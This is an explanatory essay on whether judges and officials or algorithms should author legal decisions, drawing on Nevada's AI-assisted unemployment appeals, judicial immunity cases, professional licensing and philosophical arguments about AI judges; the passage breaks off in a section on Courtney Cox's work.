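# Should Judges and Officials, Rather Than Algorithms, Author Legal Decisions?

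## What it means for a person to author an official decision

Courts and government agencies make rulings that settle what a particular person may have or must do, including whether a defendant goes to jail, a tenant keeps an apartment, a traveller gets a visa or an unemployed worker receives benefits. Each ruling is issued in the name of an official or office. For a long time it was safe to assume that a human being had also thought the case through, even if it was not always the official named. That assumption is no longer safe, because a program can now rate an applicant, propose a result, write the reasons or do the entire job. Judges, scholars and legislators disagree about how much of this work a person must do. To author a decision, a person must weigh the case, reach the result and form the reasons for it, and not only sign it.

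### One refusal, produced five ways

In an invented case that follows a real procedure, a hotel cook in Nevada loses his job and applies for unemployment benefits. The state refuses because his employer reports that he quit. He appeals, saying that the manager sent him home and told him not to come back.

Under Nevada's older procedure, a referee (a state employee who hears benefit appeals) handles this alone. The referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written decision within 30 days, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The referee has to decide whether to believe the cook or the manager, look up the law, and explain the outcome.

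Now suppose that, before the referee opens the file, software has compared the cook with past claimants and marked him as probably ineligible. The referee still runs the hearing and writes the ruling. Governments already use roughly similar tools. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* lists Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have invested in AI to flag possible problems in food-assistance cases. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinised those rated riskier more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool, the ministry answered that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. Palmiotto's *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024) reports that applications from certain nationalities were nonetheless more likely to fail and took longer.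 Officials might have refused those applicants anyway, so the pattern can't by itself prove that the risk rating changed any official's mind, but it does make the ministry's answer look incomplete.

A referee who edits a machine draft starts with much of the work done. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Nevada now holds these hearings on Zoom, and its software compares the transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then gives the referee a recommended decision to verify. Suppose the draft's finding is that the cook quit. A careful referee goes back to the testimony, notices what the manager admitted, reverses the finding and rewrites the paragraphs that rested on it.

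Another referee, with the same draft and a long queue of others waiting, reads the last line and clicks to approve. Nevada requires a referee to sign off on every ruling, and both of these referees have done so.

The time estimates suggest how easily reviewers could go from editing the software's rulings to simply approving them. State officials told The Nevada Independent that the software could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. An agency spokesperson added that human review could take another 10 to 30 minutes. An appeal that takes ten minutes without the software could therefore take at least fifteen with it, so the software may save no time on easy appeals. The savings would come from long, complicated appeals, where half an hour of checking would replace hours of work, and where mistakes are presumably hardest to find.

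Nobody considers the cook's case if software alone refuses him. Nevada does not do this, but some statutes allow it for other benefits. Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an officer is responsible for its operation. Services Australia's guidance lists a provision that lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions.

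| How the refusal comes about | Who reaches the result | Who writes the reasons | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | Referee | Referee | Referee |
| Official sees a score | Referee, with the score in mind | Referee | Referee |
| Official edits a machine draft | Referee, starting from the software's proposal | Software, then referee | Referee |
| Official clicks to approve | Software, in practice | Software | Referee |
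| Software alone | Software | Software, or a standard form | The agency, in its own name |

Deciding, writing and signing are separate acts in these versions. Deciding means settling what happened and applying the law to reach a result. Writing means setting out the reasons. Signing gives the ruling its legal force and attaches a name to it. A person can author a ruling without typing it. For example, a judge who tells an assistant "the notice came a day late, so the eviction fails" has already reached the result and formed the reason, and the assistant's wording doesn't change either.

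In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Richard Re (2024), a law professor at the University of Virginia, divides an appellate decision into the rule it lays down, the result for the parties and the written opinion. A judge can produce each part alone, produce it with guidance from AI, or delegate it to AI. The choice can differ for each part, so a judge might choose the result alone, take advice on the rule and delegate the opinion. Re notes that trial courts would need a fourth part for finding facts. The cook's appeal is almost entirely about the facts.

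The boundaries are not firm, though, because writing out the reasons can change the decision. Judges sometimes report that an opinion "will not write", meaning that trying to set out the reasons has convinced them the result is wrong. Re expects something similar to happen during AI-assisted drafting, so that a judge who wanted help only with the prose ends up with a different outcome. The opposite worry is that benefits referees who receive reasons already written, in smooth prose, may never run into the difficulty that could have shown them the result was wrong.

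### Coded rules, statistical scores and language models

How much goes wrong, and how visibly, depends partly on the kind of software.

Coded rules are instructions that programmers write in advance, such as an instruction to refuse a claim if savings exceed the limit. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, records what the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most UK benefits, told the charity about its use of automation. The department said that it does not make automated decisions and uses automation only to replace rules-based processing steps. Coded rules treat identical inputs identically, and an expert with access to the code can trace a bad result to the line that caused it. But if a programmer misreads the statute when translating it into code, the program repeats the error in every case the rule covers. Coded rules also leave no room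 for discretion, the freedom that law sometimes gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes. A program could calculate the cook's weekly payment, but it could not work out from a rule whether he or the manager is telling the truth.

A statistical score uses past cases to estimate how likely something is, such as an error in a claim. It describes people who resemble the claimant in the respects the data record, so it can be accurate on average but wrong about the cook, and it provides no legal reason for refusing him. If earlier officials looked harder at some nationalities, they will have found more problems among them, and a score based on their files will rate those nationalities as riskier. Outsiders often cannot check whether this has happened. The Home Office withdrew its visa tool in August 2020 before a court could hear the challenge, and Palmiotto notes that the full details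 of the algorithm remain unknown.

Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write a ruling from a case file, raise a different problem because their output already looks like reasons. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Nevada used a Google service, rather than training a new model, to build a system that retrieves passages from a database of state unemployment law and previous appeals and bases its answers on them. Retrieval is supposed to keep the model close to the law. But when the agency tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to an incorrect Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both faults.

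The contract requires that state workers judge the system's decisions correct 90 percent of the time, and the state wants somewhat better than that. A system that just met the contract would still give referees a wrong decision in one appeal out of ten, so referees would have to catch many errors. A fluent draft may also misstate the reason for the result. Re warns of automated explanations that have no connection to the actual basis for a ruling, and a reader who sees only the finished text would have trouble noticing the mismatch.

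### Clerks, templates and ministers

Few officials work alone from first page to last, so all this should not be compared with one who does. Re observes that law clerks, the lawyers who assist American judges, ghostwrite the vast majority of judicial opinions. Judges also borrow from the parties' filings and from scholarly articles, sometimes without attribution. Re likens a judge's chambers to an art studio in which a master manages the apprentices' work and signs it. He calls the product "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that somebody else wrote and the judge then officially endorsed.

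How much of a ghostwritten opinion is the judge's own depends on the people involved. John Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, writes in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026), a column against his old court's trial of AI-drafted rulings, that a judge supervises the research attorney directly, can train the attorney in the judge's own approach, and can ignore the work or have the attorney reassigned. Kralik threw some drafts away. His last research attorney knew his viewpoints so well that he regarded her as an extension of his approach. This is one judge's recollection in an argument for human judging, and a colleague with a heavier docket may have signed more drafts and discarded fewer. Still, his account shows that a ghostwritten opinion is plausibly the judge's own when the judge has instructed the attorney beforehand and is really willing to reject the draft.

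Agencies divide authorship among more people. A refusal letter often consists of standard paragraphs that someone at headquarters wrote years earlier, and the officer picks the right ones and fills in dates and amounts. The decision may carry the name of someone even further removed from the case. British law assigns many benefit decisions to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who could not read them all. The *Social Security Act 1998* therefore lets an officer make them under the minister's authority, and the same subsection lets the officer's computer make them too. According to an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, the section presumes that a human is responsible for the computer's operation, but a person can have that responsibility without having considered the claim.

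### Who decides today, and with what licence

In the occupations usually taken as the model, a licence involves proof of competence on entry, duties while in practice, and removal for breach. California's judges come close to that model. Section 15 of the California Constitution's *Article VI Judicial* bars anyone from being a judge of a court of record unless they have spent the preceding 10 years as a member of the State Bar or as a judge of such a court in California. All the state's courts are courts of record, so the rule also covers those that hear minor cases. Kralik takes the section to mean that, for now, only humans can be judges.

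Section 9 suspends a Californian judge's membership of the Bar while the judge holds office. A separate body, the Commission on Judicial Performance, handles discipline instead. Subject to possible review, it can admonish, censure or remove a judge for wilful misconduct or persistent failure to perform the job. A judge it removes also loses the right to practise law until the Supreme Court orders otherwise. So a judge is still in substance a licensed professional, with the office serving as the licence.

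Elsewhere in the United States the requirement can be light. Route Fifty (2017) compared a barber in Billings, Montana, who needs 1,500 hours of practice, with a Montana justice of the peace, who can jail a defendant for up to six months but needs only a four-day certification course and the approval of the county's voters. It counted 28 states that required every judge in misdemeanor (minor criminal) cases to be a lawyer. Of the other 22, 14 gave a defendant sentenced to jail by a non-lawyer judge the right to seek a new trial before a lawyer, and eight did not.

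The most thorough count of low-level state courts in general is Greene and Renberg's *Judging Without a J.D.* (2022). They searched the statutes and court websites of all fifty states and the District of Columbia, and found 32 states in which at least some judges may sit without a law degree. An earlier article by Justin Weinstein-Tull, using data from the National Center for State Courts, had put the figure at 26. In 17 states such judges may decide evictions. Greene and Renberg also studied North Carolina, where more than 80 percent of magistrates, the judges who hear evictions and small debts, have no law degree. They open with Maya, a tenant based on several people's experiences, who is evicted by a magistrate with less than six months in the job and no legal training. Most people in these courts have no attorney, so the landlord's lawyer may be the only person in the room who knows the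 law.

Officials' authority is in dispute as well as their training. *Many Nevada evictions are OK'ed by unelected hearing masters* (Mueller, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which attorneys argue that letting hearing masters approve evictions gives them more power than the state constitution allows. A law degree would not answer that objection, which is about who gave the hearing masters the power to decide.

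Inside agencies, the people who decide generally hold no professional licence. They are employees, qualified by a post, some training and a grade. After Brexit, the UK scheme under which European residents could apply to stay received more than 7.2 million applications. Palmiotto writes that software sorted them by complexity and sent the harder ones to higher-graded caseworkers. A grade ranks an official within the organisation, and the employer can discipline or dismiss an official who does the job badly, but there is no outside register to strike them from. The US Department of Veterans Affairs likewise relies on claims processors, and its officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace them. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026), Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, passed on employees' reports that the department's claims technology was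 producing incorrect information.

### Human, licensed, author

People who want to keep algorithms from deciding cases tend to defend three claims together, and the cook's appeal pulls them apart.

The claim that the author should be human rules out decisions made by software alone. Whether it also rules out an official clicking to approve a refusal that software recommended depends on how strictly one takes the word "author", because the official approved the refusal but did not weigh the case.

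Requiring the author to be a licensed professional would disqualify some people even when no software is involved. It would disqualify a Nevada referee without a professional licence who heard the cook in person and wrote every word of the ruling. It would also disqualify most of North Carolina's magistrates and the caseworkers who decided who could stay in Britain after Brexit.

The claim that an official should write the decision, and not merely approve it, also applies in courts where everyone is a lawyer. On a strict reading, a judge who signs an opinion written by a clerk fails this requirement, just as a referee does who signs one written by a machine. A milder version requires only that the judge reach the result and form the reasons, and allows any person or machine that drafts well to do the writing.

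Being human, holding a law licence and authoring a decision don't always go together. A lay magistrate who hears an eviction case and writes the ruling unaided is a human author without a licence. A Californian judge with ten years at the Bar who approves a draft ruling without reading it is human and licensed, but hasn't authored the ruling.

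## The case for a professional who answers for the decision

If the hotel cook was wrongly refused, he will want to know who made the mistake and what he can do about it. Frank Pasquale (2019), a law professor, argues in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* that people must always be able to get these answers from a legal system. In his view, a particular person must be responsible for each legal judgment and have to explain it, even when software did much of the work.

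### From a rule of law to a rule of persons

The argument begins with the old ideal of "a rule of law, not of men", which means that settled rules should govern people, not the wishes of whoever holds power. Some advocates of legal software take this literally and reason that, because human officials are biased and make mistakes, removing them should bring the ideal closer. In Pasquale's example of complete success, a red-light camera imposes a fine and the money leaves the motorist's bank account, with no appeal and no way for an individual official's bias to affect the outcome.

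But people still made the choices that matter, deciding whether the owner pays when somebody else was driving and whether a medical emergency is an excuse. In Pasquale's view, automation only moves responsibility from lawyers, regulators and judges to the people who write the code that replaces them. A motorist would have a much harder time finding the programmer than finding a judge, and the programmer owes him no explanation and may never have thought about a situation like his. Pasquale therefore wants to add "a rule of persons, not machines" to the older ideal.

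So far the argument requires only that a named person answer for the decision. A city could meet that requirement by publishing the name of the camera's chief engineer and having her reply to letters. To show that a person must take part in making the decision, Pasquale needs a further premise, which he draws from legal language. Lawyers often depend on the ambiguity that programmers try to remove, because a word like "reasonable" lets them deal with situations that nobody foresaw.

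One of Pasquale's examples is a US health-privacy rule that makes hospitals post a notice for patients to read. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University broke this rule into parts that a computer can handle, such as who must act, what they must do and why. Pasquale asks what happens when a patient reads little English, or refuses to sign and stands helpless at the registration kiosk. A programmer could write a response for each of these cases, but a person has to notice the ones the programmer didn't foresee. Pasquale also discusses the grid of preset factors that the US Social Security system introduced for deciding disability claims. The grid could have been a first step towards automating those decisions, but he reports that discretion soon returned because the circumstances of sick and disabled people varied too much.

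In these examples, coded rules failed. A language model can at least read a file that nobody anticipated, so the examples are weaker evidence against Nevada's drafting tool than against a camera.

Pasquale also relies on the legal theorist Richard Fallon, who distinguishes several accounts of the rule of law. On one account, officials need only apply clear rules that lawmakers announced in advance, which a camera can do. Pasquale wants room for a more demanding account, on which the state also owes people fair procedure, a reasoned explanation of how existing law settles their case, and review by a court. He wrote before language models could produce fluent explanations, and whether an explanation has to come from a person is a separate dispute.

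Pasquale concludes that software should help professionals, not replace them. This is the first of four rules for people who build AI systems in *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book. Doctors and pharmacists already work with automated alarms that warn of a possibly dangerous prescription but leave the decision to them. Another rule is that a system must always indicate who created, controls and owns it. Under these two rules, the referee would still decide the cook's appeal, and the cook would be told which company supplied the software.

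Pasquale doesn't want a professional for every legal task. He thinks it makes sense to get a fishing licence from a chatbot, and he accepts software in place of a lawyer when little is at stake and the person is unlikely to get better help. Prison sentences are at the other extreme, and he says even the strongest supporters of automation don't want robots to hand them down. An unemployment appeal falls somewhere in between, and he offers no precise test for such cases. His 2019 article touches on judges and regulators, but it is mainly about lawyers who advise clients in civil matters, so anyone who uses it to defend human judges is extending its argument.

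Reviewers who liked the book wanted to know who would enforce its rules. Squitieri, in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, says Pasquale gives little detail and relies too heavily on federal regulators, although American states handle much of the regulation of professions. Ben Shneiderman, in *Humanizing Automation*, for Issues in Science and Technology, asks which agencies could set deadlines and penalties.

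### What a licence adds to being human

Pasquale's argument supports having a human being explain the decision, but it does not obviously require that person to be licensed. According to Squitieri, Pasquale's working definition of a profession is "capacious" and includes many unionised workers. Nevada's referees and the claims processors at the Department of Veterans Affairs could qualify as professionals under it. Pasquale values a bargain in which workers get some say over how they do their work and accept duties to advance the common good.

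A formal licence makes that bargain enforceable. Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a legal scholar writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, lists standardised training and tribunals of fellow professionals alongside the entry test, the continuing duties and the threat of removal, none of which applies to someone just because they are human.

Suppose a supervisor tells two reviewers to clear sixty disability files a day, which is too many to read. One reviewer is a registered nurse and the other has no licence. Either can object, and either may be dismissed for it. But the nurse could lose her licence for signing unread files, which gives her a reason to refuse that the supervisor can't remove. If she signs anyway, a finding against her can follow her to her next employer, whereas an unlicensed reviewer's bad record may stay in a personnel file.

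Pasquale's sharpest example is DoNotPay, an app for contesting parking tickets that its makers advertised in 2016 as "just like a real lawyer". The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make clients waive malpractice claims in advance unless the clients have independent legal advice. DoNotPay's terms disclaimed liability for errors and had users agree to cover any losses and legal fees the company incurred because of their use of the service. Pasquale concludes that an app that avoids such basic duties is not a lawyer.

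Licensed professionals already answer for what AI writes for them. In August 2026, a federal judge in Arizona formally reprimanded an attorney over AI-generated errors in four filings. The judge said the errors showed negligence even if the attorney had not intended them (Mealey's, *Arizona Attorney Hit With Formal Reprimand For AI Errors*, 2026).

A licence is limited evidence of competence, though, because it shows only that someone once passed a test, which may have had little to do with the case at hand. A surgeon who knows a great deal about spines, for example, may know nothing about the legal definition of disability.

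### One wrong decision, four authors

In another invented case, a warehouse worker with a spinal injury loses her disability payments because whoever decided her case overlooked a letter from her surgeon. By the time anyone finds the letter, she has gone eight months without the money and lost her apartment. Who has to answer for that depends on who authored the decision.

A litigant almost certainly can't sue the judge who decided her case. The strongest recent example is *Phillips v. Parlade*, which a federal court in Nevada decided on 12 August 2026. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, had filed five motions in his own family-court case. Judge Mari Parlade denied them together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said that his motions did include the heading, only not in capital letters.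 He took the fact that Parlade's ruling missed it as proof that software had reviewed the motions and that she had not checked the result. He sued her for delegating her decision to AI "without any discretionary human thought".

That is thin evidence, since a hurried clerk could have missed the heading too. In an *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada also counted this as at least Phillips's tenth federal case over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and noted that he had won none of them.

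The court never decided whether Parlade had used AI. Judges have absolute immunity from suits for damages, even when they act maliciously, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly lacked all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied to a ruling with no human thought behind it. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider whether it is a normal judicial function, whether the events took place in chambers, whether the controversy centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Judge Gloria Navarro found that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function, that the dispute concerned Phillips's own pending case, and that nobody alleged that any events took place outside chambers. Phillips had cited no authority for his jurisdiction argument. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so he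 cannot bring it again.

None of the factors Navarro applied concerns who did the thinking. Issuing the ruling in the judge's name was enough for immunity. Navarro's decision doesn't bind other courts, and a litigant with better evidence and some legal authority might get further. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade relied on AI wholly "or at all".

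Immunity blocks only a suit for damages against the judge. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who discussed the ruling in Reason, points out that a litigant can still raise the same objection on appeal, ask a higher state court for an order against the judge, or start state disciplinary proceedings. The warehouse worker could therefore get her payments back on appeal, though not damages from the judge for the lost apartment. But appellate judges mostly look for errors in a ruling, so a correct ruling written by software might well survive. Disciplinary proceedings are better suited to examining how the judge reached the decision.

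**An unlicensed official.** An agency employee has weaker protection, called qualified immunity, which blocks damages unless the official violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. That can be hard to show. Michigan residents whom the state's unemployment software had flagged for fraud sued nineteen agency employees and three contractors. By 2023 only two of the employees, both supervisors, were still in the case, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, published by FindLaw. In an earlier appeal, the same court had said that any reasonable official would have known not to cut off benefits without notice and a hearing. But the evidence then showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. No earlier case had clearly established that this process was unlawful, so the supervisors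 were immune, and the court did not decide whether the notices were lawful.

The supervisors were in court over the forms and questionnaires, not because they had weighed anyone's claim. An official who had personally overlooked the surgeon's letter would be easier to identify but probably no easier to sue, because an honest mistake about one document rarely violates a clearly established right. Her employer could discipline or dismiss her, but no professional body could.

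An agency's claimants have the most options when they seek a reversal. A Michigan claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative law judge, ask for a rehearing, appeal to a commission and finally go to court. But she had to protest within 30 days, or the fraud finding became final.

If a licensed doctor reviews the worker's file for the agency, the state medical board can investigate her and may suspend or revoke her licence. But the board's power could depend on whether the state counts reviewing files as practising medicine. A patient can sue a treating doctor for malpractice, but a doctor who only reads the file for an agency may not owe the worker the same duty, and might share an official's immunity. The agency can dismiss the doctor, and the worker can use the same appeals as before.

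Software vendors have no judicial immunity, but a claimant still needs a law that covers what they did. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the risk score used in New Jersey's bail system after a man whom a court there had released before trial allegedly murdered her son. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), which sets no binding precedent, the Third Circuit rejected her product-liability claim. It reasoned that the score was not a "product" because nobody distributed it commercially and a formula is neither a tangible object nor much like one. The trial judge had also observed that the score informs a judge's decision and does not replace it, according to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), an account from the defendant's side.

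The Michigan vendors did worse, telling the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that the claimants' injuries were not fairly traceable to them. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the judge later found enough evidence that one vendor, FAST Enterprises, had helped deprive people of property without due process, though the agency was ultimately responsible. Claims against two contractors were still pending when the appeals court ruled for the supervisors.

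Rodgers relied on product law and the Michigan claimants on the Constitution, so the two cases don't prove a general rule. But they suggest that putting a human in charge could leave an injured person with fewer people to sue. If a judge uses the software but makes the final decision, the vendor can say that the judge decided, and the judge is immune. A court may find it easier to connect the vendor to the harm when the software makes the finding itself.

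| Author of the mistake | Sued for damages? | Disciplined by an outside body? | Dismissed? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Almost never | Yes, in state proceedings | Only by special procedures, or by voters in some states | Yes, on appeal |
| Unlicensed official | Only for violating a clearly established right | No | Yes, by the agency | Yes, often at several levels |
| Licensed clinician | Possibly, depending on her duty to the claimant | Yes, if the board has power over this work | Yes, by the agency | Yes, as for an official |
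| Software vendor | Possibly, if some law covers the software's role | Generally no | The agency can end the contract | The claimant appeals the agency's decision |

The judge comes closest of the four to the professional ideal but is also the hardest to sue. Immunity protects a judge more completely than any terms of service could, which weakens the comparison with DoNotPay when it is applied to courts. If judges should author decisions because they "answer" for them, answering has to mean that they explain themselves, face reversal and risk removal. Those are real burdens, but they don't compensate the worker for the lost apartment.

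### Blame without control

A human signature can also make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that operator had little control. Elish compares this to the front of a car crumpling to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

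In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Managers had also tolerated for weeks the clogging that began the accident. News reports still concentrated on human error. Elish sees the same pattern in the response to a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, but attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down.

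A benefits referee who has a long queue and reviews decisions drafted by a machine could end up in a similar position. The agency chose the software and set the workload, and reviewers are prone to defer to a machine's recommendation. If a refusal proves wrong, the agency can say that a state employee approved it. A review of Pasquale's book in *Book Reviews* warns of a related problem in medicine, where using AI leaves the legal risk with medical professionals while taking away their autonomy.

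Elish's cases are a few well-known accidents, and she writes about public blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The operators could not see the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. Wrong benefit decisions are usually discovered slowly too, so perhaps the software will get its share of the blame. A judge who releases a defendant based on a risk score is more likely to be blamed, because a murder by that defendant would be in the news within hours.

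The best reply to Elish is that her operators were watching systems other people had designed to run without them, and were not authors. A referee who hears the witnesses, reads the file and forms her own reasons does control the result, so it is fair to hold her responsible for it. The crumple zone is therefore a problem for people who merely approve decisions, and it supports requiring them to write the decisions, or at least reach them themselves. But this reply works only if the agency gives the referee enough time and lets her reject drafts without penalty. A licence may help her insist on both, but it could equally make it more convincing to blame her.

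### Who profits from the requirement

Lawyers gain when the law reserves work for them, and economists and antitrust officials have long been suspicious of such rules. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department criticised North Carolina in 2016, when the state was revising its regulation of software-based legal services. Pasquale says they threatened antitrust action and framed the matter as an attack on lawyers' self-protection.

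He thinks their economics was weak. He would have preferred them to support state bans on the clauses that let software sellers escape liability, so that lawyers and software could compete on equal terms. He also notes that software companies protect their incomes. For example, the US government could calculate the tax owed by people with simple returns and send them a bill, but the company behind the tax program TurboTax spent millions lobbying against the idea.

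That reply shows that both sides have interests, but it does little to help a person who can't afford a lawyer. Pasquale himself cites a 2009 estimate that lawyers dealt with fewer than a fifth of the legal problems of low-income Americans. There was one legal aid attorney for every 6,415 low-income people. This shortage of help is why he tolerates software in some low-stakes matters.

The objection applies less to judges and referees, who draw salaries and don't sell their rulings to the parties. But if every referee and magistrate needed a law licence, North Carolina would have to replace or train most of its magistrates, and claimants might wait longer for hearings. A state would need to show that licensed adjudicators make better decisions, or at least more accountable ones, by enough to justify the wait. The case for licensing is strongest where the work takes great expertise and the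 public can't easily judge its quality. Sharma writes that even licensing's harshest critics concede this. Deciding whether a spinal injury prevents someone from working is probably work of that kind.

### Licensing the builders instead

Sharma would instead license the engineers who build AI. She argues that harmful AI comes largely from bad engineering, because engineers don't know how to build better systems or their employers tell them not to. Her main example is the hundreds of medical AI tools that developers rushed out during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers found basic errors in how the tools had been trained or tested and concluded that none was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some.

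Under her proposal, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. They would help write binding standards for each field, and their peers would investigate complaints. She would license individuals rather than companies because engineers make the design choices, and because someone who could lose a licence may refuse a company's order. She also prefers to act before a product exists, since regulators and courts struggle to inspect a finished system.

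Bryan Choi doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has not agreed on what good practice is. Sharma answers that a field comes to agree by forming a profession. She may be right in the long run, but a tribunal can't fairly discipline an engineer for breaking a standard nobody has written yet. Large systems also have many builders, and Elish notes that the number of people behind the Therac-25 made it hard to see who was responsible.

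Licensing engineers would meet part of Pasquale's complaint, because the programmers who inherit responsibility would have to answer to someone. But they would still be distant from the people their systems affect, which Squitieri reports is central to Pasquale's worry. The two kinds of licence suit different mistakes. If Nevada's drafting tool cites the wrong statute in every appeal, it makes more sense to discipline an engineer who failed to test it properly than a referee who missed the error once. If the tool works as designed and the referee wrongly believes the manager over the cook, the referee should answer for the mistake, because no engineer heard the testimony.

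## Must reasons come from a person, or is a better result enough?

Suppose Nevada's drafting tool improved until it wrote, word for word, the rulings a good referee would write on appeals like the hotel cook's. Pasquale would object that nobody could answer for the ruling. But a claimant who mainly wants the right result, with reasons he can follow, might think nothing is lost by letting the software decide. Anyone who still objects would have to explain what is missing.

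### A correct ruling with no rationale

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines two creatures that can predict a judge's rulings perfectly. One is a Martian physicist who knows where every particle is and calculates what ink will come out of the court's printer. The other, a "syntax monster", uses word patterns in existing texts to calculate which words the judge would write. People then give both creatures the judges' jobs, and one of them rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings.

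When Tom asks why he lost, the Martian can truthfully answer only that particles were arranged so that a human judge would have ruled against him, and the monster can cite only patterns of words. These answers explain what caused the ruling, but they give Tom no reason to think he owes the money. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle. He would say the same if a human judge's only explanation was that she had missed lunch.

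This sets a low standard for judges, because the rationale doesn't have to be correct or even thoughtful. An official who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, since "there is a rule that requires this" is at least an attempt to justify the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI systems that work by finding correlations in data can't meet this standard, however accurate they become, because better data would improve their forecasts without turning them into reasons. His argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes, lacking consciousness or being impossible to inspect.

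He doesn't object to a machine that forecasts markets, because an economist's forecast rests on correlations too. His argument also doesn't seem to apply to coded rules, because a program that enforces a savings limit isn't predicting what an official would do.

### Volokh's blind contest

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote about the Nevada immunity ruling, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people should evaluate an AI judge's results, not its process. If a program diagnoses illnesses reliably, he reasons, hospitals should use it whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and he would treat judging the same way. He expects that an AI judge would have to write opinions to be credible, but he thinks good written reasons are enough.

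Volokh's proposed test is named after John Henry, a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers carry out the same ten tasks. A panel of ten experts rates the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. Volokh calls this standard the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion", since a program only has to match the people it would replace. A program proposed for the Supreme Court would therefore have to match experienced appellate judges.

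On questions of law, the panel would rate how persuasive each opinion was. Volokh reasons that a program able to write persuasive briefs could write the best argument for each possible result and then choose the most persuasive one. If the experts are persuaded, they have concluded that the result is correct. He would first have the program draft opinions, as a staff attorney does, and let it decide cases once judges were consistently adopting its drafts. He proposes a different test for finding facts, so a high persuasion score wouldn't show that software could decide whether to believe the cook or his manager.

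The test can't measure what Ebrahimi Afrouzi says is missing, because its panel sees only finished texts, and in his story the monster's texts are identical to a judge's. He points out that Volokh deliberately asks an AI judge only for reasons that support its decision, not for an explanation of why it reached that decision.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks it matters whether a court weighs reasons or forecasts an outcome and then attaches an argument, because the law often allows more than one defensible outcome. In those cases, the losing side has to accept the ruling partly because of how the court reached it. A human court can say that it weighed reasons, but a court that started from a forecast can't, even if its argument is good. A person could check each argument from scratch, but would then be doing the judge's job, which would make the software redundant.

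With a small change, Volokh's test could help check whether the software's stated reasons drive its decisions. Suppose the software refuses the cook's claim on the stated ground that he ignored an order to return to work. Experimenters could delete the order from the transcript and run the case again. If the software still refuses the claim but gives another reason, the first reason probably wasn't driving the result. A system that passed many such checks would be treating people according to its stated reasons, which is much of what a claimant wants from reasons, though Ebrahimi Afrouzi would presumably still call it only a very good forecaster.

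Whether he would be right depends on a claim about minds. Critics can say that a judge's reasoning is also just cells firing. He replies that this confuses two levels. In his account, brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits, while conscious reasoning happens at a higher level and, on what he calls the consensus view, doesn't reduce to the cells. An algorithm's calculations, he says, do reduce to its circuits. He insists that he assumes nothing about how brains work, but his reply seems to depend on this difference between brains and computers. A reader who thinks that a large statistical system could also come to follow rules at some higher level has no reason to accept his reply.

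Juries trouble him more because a jury gives no reasons, and its members may have voted the same way for different reasons. He sketches several answers and admits that he may have to limit his argument to trials without a jury.

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, has put a similar view in more practical terms. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) carries the abstract of his paper. He argues that a court's power to bind the parties depends on a case-specific justification that a human judge has authored and can defend. Under his proposal, judges could use software for support as long as human-authored reasoning legally decided the case.

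### The judge who flips a coin

In *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, doubts these arguments' assumption that human judges supply what software lacks. She thinks people who demand explanations want the reasons in a judge's opinion to match the reasons that actually produced the decision. She argues that even honest, unbiased judges often can't provide this, because they are sometimes unsure what a judge ought to do.

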